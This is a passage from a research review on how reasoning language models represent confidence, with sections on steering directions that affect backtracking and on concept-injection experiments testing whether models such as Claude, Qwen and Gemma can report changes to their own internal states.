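All of these results come from interventions. The researchers also correlated the projection of unsteered activations onto the confidence direction with whether the model stopped at that proposal. The rank correlation was 0.49 in Olmo 3, 0.64 in Qwen3 and zero in the distilled model. The highest possible value for this yes-or-no outcome was 0.87.

This is surprising because steering had its largest effects in the distilled model. In that model, the projection does correlate with the probability of a backtracking word (−0.46), so the direction is related to the next word but not to whether the model is about to finish. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which Olmo 3 and Qwen3 underwent, may strengthen the link between confidence and stopping. This is plausible, because a distilled model learns to stop where its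 teacher stopped, but the comparison involves one distilled model and two others that differ from it in many ways.

In Olmo 3 and Qwen3, the projection also predicts stopping better than the rating does. On traces with a wrong final answer, the rating barely correlates with stopping (0.09 and −0.03), while the projection still does (0.36 and 0.58). The activations at the proposal therefore seem to contain information relevant to stopping that is missing from the rating.

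Some traces end in resignation rather than confidence, with a sentence such as "Given how much time I have spent, I think I will go with X". The researchers conclude that high confidence may be enough for a model to commit to an answer but isn't necessary. They also caution that steering doesn't show that models rely on the direction to the same extent when they aren't steered. They found no significant difference in the entropy of the model's token probabilities between final and earlier proposals, although Yan and colleagues had found slightly higher entropy just before reflection.

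### What a stated confidence reflects

A direction computed from confidence ratings can only be as informative as the ratings. A model may derive its rating from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, which is the simplest explanation. Neuroscientists would call this a first-order account, because the signal that produces the decision also produces the confidence. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the decision, so the system can detect an error after making the decision.

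In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these accounts mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B, using trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. Steering at the line break still changed the rating, with the strongest effects around layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt also changed the rating, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

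This order suggests that the model evaluates its answer right after reading it, stores the result at the line break and retrieves it when asked. To check that the line break stores confidence rather than the answer's content, the researchers copied its activation from one question to another. Activations from a low-confidence answer lowered the rating of a high-confidence one, and vice versa. Swaps between two answers of similar confidence controlled for general disruption.

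The steering vectors can't simply encode words like "perhaps", because GPT-4o-mini found no hedging words in the answers, which were mostly a few tokens long. They also don't simply separate right answers from wrong ones, because both groups contained only questions that Gemma had answered correctly. Each added vector was 6% or 15% as long as the activation. Kumaran and colleagues say that all these changes stay within the natural range, but their figures clearly support this only for the 6% setting. At 15%, the steered activations had cosine similarities of 0.992 to 0.994 with the originals, while 95% of natural pairs exceed 0.998. Even so, this changed the activation far less than adding a vector as long as the activation itself would.

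Six summaries of the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in ratings, and activations at the line break explained a further 38%. The researchers conclude that the model's evaluation of the answer is richer than its token probabilities. But the average token probability predicted whether an answer was correct slightly better than the rating did (AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71), so some of the extra variation may reflect things other than correctness, such as how familiar the topic is.

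They repeated part of the study with a reasoning model, Magistral Small. Information about the eventual rating increased through the trace and peaked at its last token. However, Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", and the questions were trivia, so this is limited evidence about long mathematical reasoning with frequent backtracking.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), by several of the same researchers, links confidence to another behaviour, declining to answer. Steering changed how often Gemma declined from 66.5% to 7.0%. The steering vector came from contrasting trials on the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in declining. Because declining was already part of this contrast, the result is weaker evidence that a confidence signal transfers between tasks than the rating direction's effect on backtracking.

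### The case for a signal about the reasoning

The confidence direction is hard to explain as merely promoting particular words, because it changes digits in one place and words like "Wait" in another, and the logit lens shows neither. A single estimate of reliability that both outputs depend on would explain the results. It would also explain why transfer goes only one way, because the estimate can influence the choice to continue, but steering that choice directly doesn't change the estimate.

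The direction may still reflect a behavioural mode, in which an assertive model gives higher ratings, hedges less and stops sooner regardless of how well its reasoning is going. When the researchers added the confidence direction and let the model rewrite a proposal, the new sentence was often more assertive, which fits both readings. Evidence that the direction tracks how well the reasoning is going would count against a pure mode. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues measured whether the projection onto the direction predicts stopping, but not whether it is higher for correct answers.

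Other work shows that activations carry this kind of information. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) and *Reasoning Theater* (2026), in which probes decode the answer or predict its correctness before the trace ends. Such probes may detect only how hard the question is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) checks for this in looped models, which run each token through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer, activations barely improved predictions of correctness across questions once the baseline included difficulty. But they still separated correct from incorrect attempts at the same question, where difficulty can't explain the difference. The same-question comparison is more relevant to backtracking, which requires assessing the current attempt and not just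 the problem.

Given these results, the confidence direction most likely represents a signal about the reasoning, at least in Olmo 3 and Qwen3. The evidence still lacks a measurement in the same models showing that the direction used for steering also tracks correctness within a question.

### "My confidence" or the quality of the answer

The direction could represent how good the current answer looks, whoever gave it. It could also represent the model's sense of its own uncertainty, as the word "my" in the rating prompt suggests, but the first reading assumes less and would predict almost all of the same results. A model that represents an answer as good should rate it highly, stop checking and state it firmly. The words from the logit lens fit this reading well, since "flawless" and "questionable" describe answers rather than the people who give them. The lists also include "uncertain",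 which could describe either.

The experiments don't separate the two readings. The researchers tried three rating scales (0 to 9, 1 to 100, and low to high), but all three prompts begin "My confidence in this answer". No experiment in the main text or appendices includes a rating of another person's answer. Kumaran and colleagues likewise always described the answer as one "you previously provided". Since "my" or "you" appears in both the high-rated and low-rated examples, a component for ownership could cancel in the subtraction here too.

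The question of ownership is harder still because, given the same preceding text, a language model computes the same activations at a token whether it generated the text or is reading it. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this when they paste earlier answers back into a prompt. The model has no record outside the text of having written an answer. It can only infer authorship from clues in the text, such as the chat format or the phrase "your answer", or from how closely the answer matches what it would have written.

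Such clues can affect confidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found that seeing its earlier answer made a model more confident in it, but not when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. So confidence doesn't depend only on the content of the answer. But a direction could still track answer quality regardless of who wrote the answer, while giving higher values to the model's own answers.

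Another approach is to test whether a model can predict its own correctness better than another model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's correctness on multiple-choice questions. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did, probably because it had learned more of the right answers. The models also had little advantage in predicting their own correctness when they had to do so without seeing an answer. These results favour the answer-quality reading, but they only show what two ordinary models can learn to report, and the models' activations may contain more.

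*Masked by Consensus* (2026) applies the same idea to activations. It separates public information, which any model can get from the question, from private information, such as whether this model recalled a fact. To tell them apart, it trains one probe to predict model A's correctness from A's activations and another to predict it from model B's activations on the same questions. If the second probe does just as well, the first probe's success is no evidence of private information. Nobody has applied this test to the confidence direction.

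The best evidence that activations carry information about more than answer quality comes from errors that a model can fix. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), which follows up the work on stored confidence, a model checks its answer and then tries to correct it. Activations at the line break after the answer predicted which errors the model could correct, while its stated confidence and token probabilities did not. Two equally bad answers may differ in whether the model can fix them, because that depends on what the model knows. The prediction could still rest partly on how common the relevant fact is, which is public information. If it doesn't, the activations concern the model in Recanati's sense, but they need not represent the model as the owner of the error.

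Two further comparisons would help distinguish the readings. The first is between an answer the model correctly identifies as wrong and one it can't assess. The answers may be equal in quality, but the model's state differs because it has reached a definite judgment only in the former case. Splitting ratings at the median can put both answers in the low group, so the current direction may mix the two states.

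In the second comparison, the model rates someone else's confidence instead of its own. Suppose a trace describes a student who is certain of an answer that the model would mark wrong, and the prompt reads "The student's confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The correct rating is 9, even though the answer is wrong. If subtracting the confidence direction lowers this rating as much as it lowers the model's ratings of its own confidence, the direction affects reports of confidence in general. If the student's rating stays at 9 but the model defends its own answers less often, the direction represents either answer quality or the model's own confidence specifically. Asking the model to grade the student's answer would then distinguish these two, because subtracting a direction for answer quality should also change the grade.

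## Experiments on whether models register their own internal states

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* reports that steering along a confidence direction changes how often a model recovers from a wrong answer. This change in behaviour doesn't show that the model can report a change in its internal state. Other researchers have tested for such reports directly by altering a model's activations, leaving the text unchanged, and asking the model whether it detects anything. Most of them inject concepts such as "bread" rather than doubt, so their results bear on backtracking only indirectly.

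### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) credits a model with introspective awareness if its description of its own state meets four criteria. The description must be accurate. It must depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. The influence must be internal, which excludes a model that infers its state by reading what it has already written. The description must also come from a metacognitive representation, meaning an internal representation of the state itself. For example, if a researcher stimulates neurons that favour the word "love", the model may write "I am thinking about love" when asked only because the stimulation affected its choice of the last word. The description would then fail the fourth criterion, because the model had no internal representation of having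 that thought.

Lindsey tested nine of Anthropic's released Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he took the activation just before a model's answer to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. He told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network and would do so in half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, he added the vector to the model's activations from just before this question until the end of the answer. An answer counted as a success if it was coherent, named the right concept, and reported an injected thought before mentioning that concept.

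Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and some of the others succeeded less often. The 20% may be somewhat too high, because Lindsey picked the best of many settings, with 50 trials for each. But false alarms can't explain it, because none of the released models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Base models raised many false alarms, and none succeeded more often than it raised them. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also raised many false alarms.

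Lindsey uses the yes-or-no question to test for metacognitive representation. The "bread" vector makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection with "yes". Injected vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole. Some step in the model must therefore turn the injected vector into information that a thought is present, or at least that something is unusual. Lindsey treats this as indirect evidence and says his experiments do not directly demonstrate metacognitive representations.

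One of the failures looks like backtracking. When Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" in a late layer, the model denied detecting anything, wrote the word in the middle of its denial, then continued "wait, that's odd" and reported an injected thought. Lindsey doesn't count such answers as successes, because the model could have noticed the stray word by reading its own output. Similarly, a "Wait" in a reasoning trace could be a response to the model's internal state or to the text it has already written.

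### What a "yes" reports

In 2026, several groups repeated the experiment on models with public weights. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) used 821 concepts and two very large models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used 500 concepts and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The rates below aren't directly comparable, because Lindsey also required the model to name the right concept, while Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers and averaged over several strengths.

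| Model | Study | Reports with an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Lindsey | About 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen3-235B | Lederman and Mahowald | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Lederman and Mahowald | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, base model | *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% |

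The models were much worse at naming the concept. Even at its best layer, Qwen named the right one in only 13.9% of trials, and 75% of its wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. They attribute correct names mostly to the steering itself, which makes the model talk about the concept. In support, they found that correct naming fell sharply when the injection stopped before the answer began.

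Lederman and Mahowald also replaced the model's earlier "Ok" in the conversation with the concept's name, so that the model appeared to have said "Bread." for no reason. Both models still never reported an injection when there was none. Their reports of injections were therefore not based just on oddities in their own earlier text, which supports the claim that the influence is internal.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated detection in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by steering only the first turn of the conversation, so the answer in a later turn had to depend on stored activations. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, that model reported 0.3% of injections by default but 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how such introspection could work. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that it has no access to the state.

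A "yes" could still mean only that the model detected something unusual. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials in Lindsey's design. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injection on these trials too. When Singh and colleagues offered "manipulated by the prompt" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and tended to report an injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

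In these errors, the model is probably wrong only about the cause of its state. A prompt about being obsessed with bread probably moves the activations towards "bread", so a model that reports an unusual thought is describing its state correctly. Singh and colleagues accept this distinction and say that a real monitor might not detect where a state came from. It is hard to dispute their narrower conclusion that correct answers in the original experiment don't show that a model represents an intervention on its activations.

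### The same injection, a different subject

Lederman and Mahowald also injected thoughts into Qwen and asked it whether a researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. This comes close to a test of ownership, because only the model named in the question changes. At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. Injection at those layers seems to make Qwen more likely to answer "yes" to this kind of question, whichever model it is about.

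At other layers, Qwen said yes more often about itself. In 29% of answers at one setting at these layers, it reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16% it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald regard the effect at these layers as robust because Qwen reported injections into itself more often than it made either of these claims.

Self-attribution predicts a gap between "me" and "another model", but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers focused on these layers because the yes-rates for the other model were low, which guarantees part of the gap. The questions may also differ in how easily an injection can change the answer. Suppose the score for "yes" minus the score for "no" starts at −2 for the question about Qwen and −6 for the question about the other model. An injection that raises both differences by 3 makes "yes" the likelier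 answer only for Qwen. Comparing the changes in these differences, not just the answers, would help to separate self-attribution from the effect of different starting points.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* varied who was speaking. With the roles reversed so that the "user" had to detect the injection, Gemma still distinguished injections from control trials, though less well. In a story about an AI reporting on its internal state, Gemma made unfounded claims of detection. Detection therefore extends beyond the assistant character, but not to every character the model writes. Lindsey leaves open to what extent models tie internal states to the assistant rather than to the user or anyone else in the text.

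### How one model arrives at the answer

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced Gemma's answer to two groups of features. "Gate" features in later layers promote the answer "No" by default. A very large number of "evidence carrier" features suppress the gates. Most of these are in the layers just after the injection, and they become more active as the injection gets stronger. When the researchers reset the main gates to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

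The gates respond much more weakly in the base model. In OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after preference training, in which the model learns to favour one answer in a pair over the other. Supervised training on only the preferred answers did not produce it. Ward and colleagues, by contrast, found the backtracking direction in the base model of Llama-3.1-8B. The models and tasks differ, but it would be unsafe to assume that whatever makes a model reconsider also lets it report a change in its state.

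Several evidence carriers respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in informal text. They resemble the conversational surprise feature that Kim and colleagues strengthened to make a model verify and backtrack more. Perhaps some of the features that register an unusual activation also make a thinking model write "Wait". The evidence for this is slight, since no small group of carriers had much effect on detection and the experiment didn't involve backtracking.

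The study also computes the average difference between the vectors of concepts that Gemma usually detects and those it usually misses. The logit-lens list for this direction has "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. The researchers suggest that the direction captures something like confidence. They computed it from vectors for words, however, so the link is tentative, and the direction may distinguish kinds of concept rather than states of the model. It also correlates with how strongly a concept's vector favours the concept's own name.

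Even a complete account of the circuit might not show whether the model represents its own state. Singh and colleagues imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation exceeds a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and depend on the activations, but it would not monitor the state as such. For that, they require a second-order representation, meaning a representation of another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Gemma's circuit is more elaborate than the threshold rule, but its output could still mean only "this activation doesn't fit here".

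### Disowning a word

In his next experiment, Lindsey asked a model which word came to mind when it read a sentence, then wrote an unrelated answer, such as "bread", as the model's response. In the next turn, he asked if the model had meant to say that or if it was an accident. Neither question mentioned injected thoughts. Models typically called the answer an accident.

He then repeated this with the "bread" vector added while the model read the sentence, before the answer. Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes invented a reason for having said it. Adding a different word's vector didn't have this effect, nor did adding the "bread" vector after the answer. So the model compares the word with something stored in its earlier activations, probably its prediction of what would come next, rather than only rereading the conversation.

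This qualifies the point that the text is a model's only record of having written something. The model's stored predictions normally come from that same text, but the model does use them, and a researcher can change them without changing the words. Because the predictions are the model's own, the comparison concerns the model in Recanati's sense.

A thinking model could use such a comparison to catch its own mistakes. If it gives 408 a probability of 0.95 as the product of 17 and 24, but random sampling picks 398, the model can detect the mismatch at the next token. But it would find the same mismatch in a student's solution, so it has detected only that 398 was unexpected. It might say "I didn't mean that" simply because the number appears in the assistant's turn. To test this, a researcher could give the odd word to a character and ask the model whether the character meant to say it. If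 the earlier injection also makes the model answer yes, the comparison tracks how expected a word is rather than who intended it.

Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told them to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Activations on the sentence's tokens were more similar to the word's vector when models were told to think about the word, but in most models the similarity stayed above the baseline even when they were told not to. In Opus 4.1, the similarity faded by the last layer, so the word had little effect on the output. Lindsey notes that this control may not require introspective awareness. These models ordinarily follow instructions about a topic, even when the topic doesn't appear in the output.

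### Tests that a model can pass by reading

Ji-An and colleagues (2025), whose work Singh and colleagues re-examined, tested a model without training it in a new ability or injecting anything into its activations. They computed a direction in those activations and labelled sentences by whether their projections onto it were high or low. They then showed the model a series of labelled sentences and asked it to label new ones. It did so better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

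If the projection is high for sentences about unkind acts, the model can learn from the examples that unkind sentences get the label 1, without any access to the projection. To check for this, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or outperformed the model's own predictions for labels based on the main axis of variation in its activations. In another check, the researchers fitted the direction to randomly shuffled labels, so that it no longer corresponded to a meaningful property of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

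Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to raise or lower the projection, with some success. Singh and colleagues reply that a model can do this by writing about the relevant topic. The same problem would affect a test in which a model reports its projection on a backtracking direction, because the projection is probably higher after a proposed answer or an inconsistent result, and the model can read both in the text.

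Behavioural tests make a model act on its confidence instead of describing it. Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses such tests. According to *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025), he found consistent but modest abilities that grow with scale. Liu and colleagues contrast this with several studies concluding that models are still far from making effective confidence judgments.

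Choices that reflect a model's confidence are better evidence that it registers its own internal states than statements like "I'm not sure", because copying human phrases wouldn't produce the right choices. But a model could also choose well by judging how hard a question looks, which anyone reading the question could do. Even a test that ruled this out would be evidence only that the model has a signal about its reliability, and that signal might not represent the reliability as the model's or anyone else's.

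### "Wait, that's not right" under steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied unprompted corrections, which are closer to backtracking. They gave five ordinary chat models 38 "explain how" prompts and used SAE features to steer every generated token towards an unrelated topic. In one example, they steered Llama-3.3-70B towards body positions while it explained probability. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a much better explanation.

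This model restarted in 7.4% of steered answers, and its final attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The smaller models improved this way less than 1% of the time. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering.

Steering changes both the activations and the text, so either could trigger the model's self-correction. To separate them, McKenzie and colleagues gave the model an off-topic opening and let it continue without steering. It corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% when they steered it. About 95% of the unsteered corrections succeeded, but only about half of the steered ones did. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a correction, and the researchers conclude that the correction is largely a response to the text.

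That result also favours one explanation of why random noise made a distilled Llama model write "Wait" more often. The noise may first cause mistakes in the text, which the model then detects as it would in anyone's text. The comparison is loose because McKenzie and colleagues didn't study thinking models, and they steered towards a topic instead of adding random noise.

The text is a weaker explanation for how the model stays on topic after correcting itself, while the steering continues. McKenzie and colleagues compared text that followed a natural correction with text that followed an on-topic passage of the same length, under the same steering. The gain over having no such passage was 2.1 times as large after a natural correction as after the on-topic passage. They also found 26 SAE features whose removal reduced restarts by 25%. Some internal process seems to resist the steering, but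 it could do so without representing the steering, let alone whose reasoning the steering disturbs.

In a further experiment, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often after training on artificial examples of self-correction, but its corrections were no more successful. Distilled thinking models may likewise learn to write "Wait" without getting better at finding mistakes, though this experiment tested only one training recipe.

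*The Value Axis* (2026) approaches the same question without intervening on the model. It proposes a direction for whether a model is on the right track and measures projections onto it in 4,550 attempts at AIME problems. It then compares the 1,584 attempts that contain a phrase such as "Wait" or "Hmm" with the rest. After 2,000 tokens, 83% of the attempts with such a phrase were still running, compared with 45% of the others, so differences late in the trace may partly reflect harder problems. Such a direction would carry information about the reasoning, and the projection could be the same for someone else's promising solution.

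### Directions for self-examination

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) looked for a direction for self-reference by having Llama 3.1 8B write two kinds of text containing the word "glint". One prompt asked the model to examine its own processing and report any "glints", which the prompt defined as moments of recognition or activation. The other asked it to describe sunrise over a lake, including how light glints off the water. The direction is the difference between the average activations at "glint" in the two kinds of text.

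He tested the direction on 20 new prompts about the model's inner processing and 20 about other things, such as how water freezes. The average projections onto the direction differed by 4.27 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the projections are normally distributed, a random prompt about inner processing would score higher than a random prompt about something else more than 99% of the time. Adding the direction while the model examined itself increased its use of introspective words by 0.59 standard deviations, so a random steered answer would contain more of these words than an unsteered one about 66% of the time.

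Neither result requires the model to represent itself. "Glint" means a flash of light in one text and a moment of recognition in the other, so the direction may separate two senses of a word or two topics. The new prompts also differ in topic. The experiments lack a comparison in which the model examines *another* system's processing using the same vocabulary. If the projection were equally high in that case, the direction would represent talk about inner processing in general.

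The steering result has a similar problem because it is based on word counts. Dadfar says the prompts for the long self-examinations, in which the model makes 1,000 numbered observations, contain no target words, but they do instruct the model to invent vocabulary for what it finds. The prompt used to extract the direction also contains "glints", and he chose the steering layer by how much steering there increased introspective words. Telling the model that it was only statistical pattern-matching had about twice the effect of steering, in the opposite direction (−1.17), so the amount of introspective language clearly depends heavily on what the prompt encourages.

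Dadfar also claims that the use of some of the invented words correlates with the model's activations. In 50 long self-examinations by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the frequency of "loop" had a correlation of 0.44 with the similarity between the lengths of successive activations. In descriptive texts, the correlation was only 0.05, although words of this kind were nine times as common. For Qwen 2.5-32B, he reports correlations between other words, such as "mirror", and other measures.

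The text could account for this. A repetitive answer is likely to have more regular activations, and a model that reads its own repetitive list could write "loop" because of the repetition it reads. Giving the finished text to a different model and asking which word describes it would test this. If that model also chose "loop", the word would provide no information about the first model's activations beyond what the text already provides.

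Berg and colleagues studied claims of experience rather than a direction for self-reference. They told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on their own focus, then asked what, "if anything", the direct subjective experience was. The models claimed an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. In three control conditions, six of the models almost never did. The seventh, Claude 4 Opus, claimed one in 82% of trials after writing about Roman history and in every trial where it got only the final question.

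The instructions encourage this kind of answer because they tell the model to stay with "the present state" and avoid "third-person explanations", and first-person description is the obvious way to comply. The controls don't include a prompt to describe another system's focus in equally immediate language.

In Llama 3.3 70B, suppressing SAE features related to deception and role-play made claims of consciousness much more common, and strengthening those features made the claims rarer. Berg and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that the claims are just role-play. But the features may help produce the denials that developers train models to give. In either case, the features concern honesty and role-play, and their effect on these claims doesn't mean they represent the model itself.

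### Asking a model about its own doubt

None of these experiments injects a backtracking or uncertainty direction and then asks the model whether someone made it reconsider. None compares a self-examination direction with one for backtracking or confidence. Such a study may not exist yet. Lederman and Mahowald turned off Qwen's thinking mode, so their results come from a model that answers immediately.

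The work on injected concepts raises the possibility that models mainly detect that something is unusual. If so, a model that says yes after an injection of doubt might have said yes after any injection. To control for this, a researcher would need to inject the backtracking direction in some trials and a "bread" vector of the same length in others, then ask the model to choose between "I became less sure", "something else changed" and "nothing changed". Suppose it chooses "less sure" in 40% of trials with the backtracking direction. If it also does so in 38% of trials with "bread", it has detected an anomaly and guessed what changed. If the figure for "bread" is 5%, its report depends on which vector the researcher injected.

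The researcher could then ask the same question about another model, as Lederman and Mahowald did. If the backtracking direction raised the scores for "the other model became less sure" and "I became less sure" equally, the model would have access to a signal of doubt without attributing it to itself. If only the "I" score rose, that would be evidence of self-attribution, though the backtracking direction itself may not be what produces it.
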